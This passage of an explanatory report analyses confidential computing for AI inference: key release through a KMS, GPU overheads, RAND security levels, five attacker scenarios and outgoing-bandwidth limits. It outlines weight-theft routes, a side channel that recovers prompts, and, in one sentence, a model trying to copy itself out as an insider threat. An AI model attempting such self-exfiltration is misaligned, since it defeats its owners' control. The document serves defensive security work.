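SGX lost this role partly because of its limited memory, its lack of GPU support, and its inconvenience. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that early enclaves required purpose-built software, while a confidential VM works much like any other VM. TEE, short for trusted execution environment, is the general name for enclaves and confidential VMs. Library OSes had already removed much of the work of adapting software to SGX, but a confidential VM doesn't need one because an ordinary Linux kernel does the same job. Including that kernel makes the TCB much larger.

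Researchers still work on SGX. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models with commodity protected hardware, cites a Python inference runtime for SGX that Steiakakis and Vasiliadis presented in 2026.

### Releasing the key

In March, NVIDIA published a reference design for protecting proprietary models on other people's machines. According to the summary *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), it uses Kata Containers, software that runs each group of containers in its own VM. A guest kernel thus replaces the host's operating system in the TCB. A key service releases the model's key after checking evidence from the hardware.

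*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the key release in more detail. The procedure resembles Haven's, except that a key management system (KMS), acting for the company, checks the attestation and sends the protected program the key for the weights. The company can keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage.

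The KMS belongs to the TCB for the weights, although none of the line counts above include it. The cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient, but the provider can then access the key. An attacker who takes over the company's cloud administrator account can also edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the VM. A KMS on the company's own machine avoids both problems, but the company has to secure it and write code that checks attestation documents correctly. The company can also run the KMS inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves that environment.

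### Sending the key straight to the GPU

With this procedure, the VM decrypts the weights before they reach the GPU, so the VM's software stays in the TCB. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the GPU can obtain the key. The CPU software then passes along ciphertext it cannot read, so it needs no protection.

Taking the CPU out of the TCB would remove far more code than replacing Linux with a library OS, but current hardware does not fully support it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected CPU for memory isolation and for checking code. They cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and the CPU is outside the TCB.

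Even if the key is hidden from the CPU, software on the CPU still chooses which routines the GPU runs, and it could combine several permitted routines to copy the weights out. Ascend-CC counters this by having the firmware attest the sequence of tasks. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest allowing only a few large routines, after someone has verified that no routine or combination of routines can leak the weights. A small TCB of this kind would still contain GPU code and firmware, but not Python or a guest kernel.

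### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on the same machine with and without the protection. SGLang, which appears in the table, is a serving program comparable to vLLM.

| Workload | Speed lost to protection |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, patched SGLang | about 1% in a typical test, 6.5% in the worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on four GPUs, tuned | about 1.5% |
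| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned | about 3% |
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the driver sends it over an encrypted channel. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added more than two milliseconds per step. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and submitting them as a single unit. In a synthetic test, that reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

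Standard SGLang loses more performance because it normally copies results back from the GPU while the next calculation runs. In protected mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, though a patch restores the overlap. Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes another 10% to 18% of that link's bandwidth, which explains the higher overhead of training.

Weights load much more slowly into a protected GPU. Asad and Grunseid report 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 for an unprotected one, so 140 gigabytes of weights would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three. This delay matters little for a server that runs for weeks.

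Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they are not neutral, but they publish bad results as well as good ones. Their figures weaken the case for splitting or disguising a model so that it can run on an unprotected GPU, because a well-tuned protected GPU loses only a few per cent of its performance.

### Services for users and designs for weights

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing are the best-known services of this type, and their main purpose is to protect users' data. Meta's system, for example, provides summaries of WhatsApp messages. *OTRO* describes it as hiding the messages both from the cloud provider and from Meta. Other companies offer or propose similar arrangements:

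| System | What it protects | Trusted software | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Private AI Compute | users' data | closed | no public source code or binary, according to *OpenPcc* |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | users' data | a whole confidential VM | Intel's attestation service checks the hardware's evidence |
| NVIDIA's reference design | weights and data | a confidential VM with its containers | the key service checks it before releasing the model's key |
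| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | weights, data or both | a program image with little third-party code | all parties can read the source and compare builds |

Only the first two are running services. *OpenPcc* criticises the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic for giving a high-level overview without an implementation that anyone could deploy. Anthropic says in its announcement of that paper, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, that it wants to protect both its own weights and its users' data.

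Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a confidential VM that runs on Intel or AMD hardware and shuts out the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud operator. Intel Trust Authority, an online service, then confirms that the attestation is authentic and that the encryption key belongs to that VM. On Intel hardware, this check is independent of Cohere but not of the processor's manufacturer. The check also can't show whether the attested program would leak a customer's data.

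Outside audits can fill part of this gap. Amazon designed its Nitro System, which also hosts enclaves, so that its operators have no access to customers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such claims hard to verify, and they cite a 2023 review of Amazon's claims by the security company NCC Group. Such a review covers the provider's system but not the PyTorch server that a customer later runs on it.

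Closed code is a bigger problem for users than for a company that protects its own weights, because only the company can tell which code the hash represents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to have access to the source code, and they recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. If the company can't make its build reproducible, the other parties can use tools that compare a compiled program with its source. These steps are all easier with less code, so user privacy gains more from a small TCB than weight secrecy does.

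A service that protects users' queries can also protect model weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a provider decrypts its weights only inside such a service, a thief has to break the same protection that guards the queries. The post gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027. But the argument applies only to copies of the weights inside the service. Training normally leaves an unencrypted copy elsewhere, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners of very dangerous models to destroy that copy or to train inside protected hardware.

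A small TCB can also conflict with keeping the model's architecture secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program image to be a generic loader that contains no secrets, because others will inspect it. They treat the architecture as confidential data that arrives encrypted. PyTorch suits this because it can load many kinds of model. Llama.cpp is smaller, but support for a secret architecture would be part of its code, so the image would reveal the architecture. The company could encrypt that part of the program, but then users could no longer check it.

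### What security guidance asks for

Pattern Labs and Anthropic take their security requirements for weights from *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Three of the levels include demands on the code that handles the weights:

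- At SL3, this code should offer only simple forms of access and use as little external code as possible.
- At SL4, the weights should be in a TEE that resists physical attacks and keeps their encryption key inside. It should run only audited and signed code, and that code may output nothing except the model's answers.
- At SL5, the weights should be on a completely isolated network or in special hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output the weights.

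RAND asks for a small TCB, although it sets no limit on lines of code. At SL4, it wants organisations to reduce the exposed code until people can review all that remains, often by hand. It adds that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because of their many dependencies. Securing one, or building a replacement, would take a very large effort.

A stock PyTorch server, with more than nine million known lines of code, falls well short of this. It also lacks the required protection against physical attacks, which GPUs with confidential computing did not offer when RAND wrote. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and suspected that standard cloud services could not provide even the isolation that SL4 requires.

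Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted a more detailed standard for SL5. They belong to a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. Their March 2026 draft covers measures that take years to prepare, and it uses the term "Weight Enclave" for an isolated network of machines in a single building. This network may contain only the minimum necessary software, and every program must be tested and signed before it can run. But the draft also places training, fine-tuning and research on the model's inner workings inside this network, and together these require much more software than answering queries does.

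RAND (2026) extended its framework beyond weights. Practice lagged far behind the guidance in 2025. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, and said that companies don't publish this information.

### Five attackers

Suppose the company now moves its whole inference server, including vLLM, PyTorch and Linux, into a confidential VM with protected GPUs on a rented machine. A KMS releases the key for the weights after attestation. The answers below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

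| Attacker | Do the weights hold? | Would a smaller TCB help? |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | yes, unless he finds a flaw at the boundary or a way to the key | somewhat |
| Client who sends crafted requests | only while the server has no flaw he can use | yes, if it removes code that reads requests |
| Author of a poisoned package | no | yes, if it removes suppliers |
| Insider who can approve a new image | no | very little |
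| Skilled attacker with physical access | no | no |

Memory encryption and attestation are meant to keep out the host administrator, but he can still attack the software in the VM that communicates with the outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the programs that contact the KMS, set up encrypted connections and look up network addresses, because the host can pose as the server at the other end. A smaller TCB with fewer of these programs gives him fewer opportunities to attack.

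The attacker may also have an easier option if the KMS still accepts the hash of an old image with a known flaw. He can start that image, let it fetch the key and then exploit the flaw. The company therefore has to delete old hashes from the policy promptly, however small the images are.

Memory encryption also doesn't hide which addresses a program uses. *OTRO* reports that an earlier attack, TDXRay, recovered users' prompts from a confidential VM on Intel hardware, with more than 90% similarity to the original text. The attack tracked the addresses used by the tokeniser, the code that splits text into tokens. The tokeniser looks up different table entries for different words, so the sequence of addresses reveals the words. The model's layers are mostly matrix multiplications, which follow the same steps whatever the numbers are, so this attack threatens users' queries much more than the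 weights.

A smaller tokeniser would leak just as much. The remedy in *OTRO* adds code that keeps several shuffled copies of the tables and replaces each copy after a certain number of lookups. This protection did not delay the first word of the answer for three of the four models tested.

A client who sends crafted requests can reach the weights through flaws like those recently found in vLLM. Replacing Linux with a library OS would do little to stop this attack, but removing unneeded image decoders or isolating the code that reads requests would make it harder.

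An attacker can also try to copy the model through ordinary queries, and the size of the TCB has no effect on that. RAND recommends limiting the number of queries per customer and watching for unusual patterns, including those spread over many accounts.

**A poisoned package** enters the server image before attestation, when the company downloads the package and builds it in. The processor measures the image correctly, the KMS recognises the hash, and the malicious code receives the weights. A reproducible build reveals tampering with the build machine but not a poisoned package, because everyone who repeats the build uses the same package.

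A small TCB is most useful in systems that hold model weights, although the number of software suppliers matters more than the number of lines of code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image, adding only the libraries the server needs and auditing those. Replacing Python and its packages with a compiled program such as llama.cpp would remove many suppliers.

Compilers and other build tools also come from suppliers, but a line count of the finished image doesn't include them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk whose speakers found that tools for building SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware. RAND recommends certified build processes for all software at SL4, but warns that the certification doesn't cover a program's dependencies or deliberately malicious source code.

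An insider who can approve a new image can add code that copies the weights and then configure the KMS to accept the new hash. If he can edit the KMS policy directly, he can give himself the key without needing an image. In both cases attestation works as designed, because it enforces whatever the authorised person decided.

Less code helps only by making a second reviewer more likely to notice an insider's addition. The rules for approval matter much more. From SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and the rule can't be bypassed. At SL4, it adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't approve a change overnight. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of especially risky models keep the KMS offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. These measures don't help if the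 insider can take the unencrypted copy left over from training.

Someone with physical access can attack the hardware. In 2025, several research groups defeated the memory encryption of current processors by inserting a device between a server's processor and its memory modules. Some of these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker who records the traffic can recognise values without decrypting them. Some of the groups used such attacks to extract the keys that sign attestation reports.

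A stolen signing key is worse for the company than a leak from one machine. The attacker can run a fake server on unprotected hardware and sign a report with the hash that the KMS accepts. The KMS then sends the attacker the key for the weights, even if the real enclave has only 250 lines of code. A GPU's memory is inside the chip package and therefore harder to tap than ordinary memory modules, but this gives little protection if the attacker can obtain the weights through a forged report.

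Published descriptions of the hardware disagree about whether it protects against an attacker with physical access. Asad and Grunseid say it does, but their measurements didn't test this. Thiergart and colleagues say that the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. After the attacks of 2025, it is safer to assume that the hardware doesn't protect against them. Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that can erase their secrets when they detect tampering, guarded buildings, and checks on a sample of accelerators before use. A company that rents a machine has to rely on the provider for all of these.

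### Limits on outgoing traffic

Model weights are large, and a thief needs most of them, so a limit on how much data can leave the building protects them even if an attacker already controls the server. This protection works whatever the size of the TCB. The limit could also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a form of insider threat.

At SL4, RAND suggests a hardware-enforced limit, such as a low-bandwidth cable, so that no more than about 5% of the weights' size can leave in a year. For one terabyte of weights, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 kilobytes per second. RAND advises calculating the limit from a version compressed to four bits per weight and adding a large safety margin, because thieves may not need full precision or every part of the model.

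A busy public server can't stay within such a limit. At four bits per weight, MiniMax-M2.7 takes up about 114 gigabytes. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, an eight-GPU server in protected mode produced 5,717 tokens per second with this model, or 23 kilobytes per second at about four bytes of text per token. At full load, the server's legitimate answers would add up to the size of the weights in 58 days. A limit of 5% of the weights' size per year would allow about 45 tokens per second, less than 1% of what the server can produce.

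RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they hardly disturb legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views can be right for different uses. A research group that mostly needs summaries of its experiments can work under a strict limit, but a public service with a model of moderate size can't. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their version works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and they suggest reducing that output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer.

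A looser limit still helps. Over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy the 114 gigabytes in about a minute and a half. If the limit equals the server's normal output, the theft takes 58 days and the thief has to replace every customer's answer with stolen data, which someone would notice. Hiding a little data in each answer instead would take much longer.

The limit has to be outside the server, where compromised code can't switch it off. On a rented machine, the cloud provider has to enforce it. The limit can then stop a malicious client or package author, provided neither controls the host. It can't stop the host administrator, who can collect the weights from unprotected memory. RAND and Thiergart et al. avoid this problem by assuming that the model's owner controls the building. A company that rents its hardware has to trust its provider to enforce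 the limit, even though it adopted confidential computing to avoid having to trust the provider.
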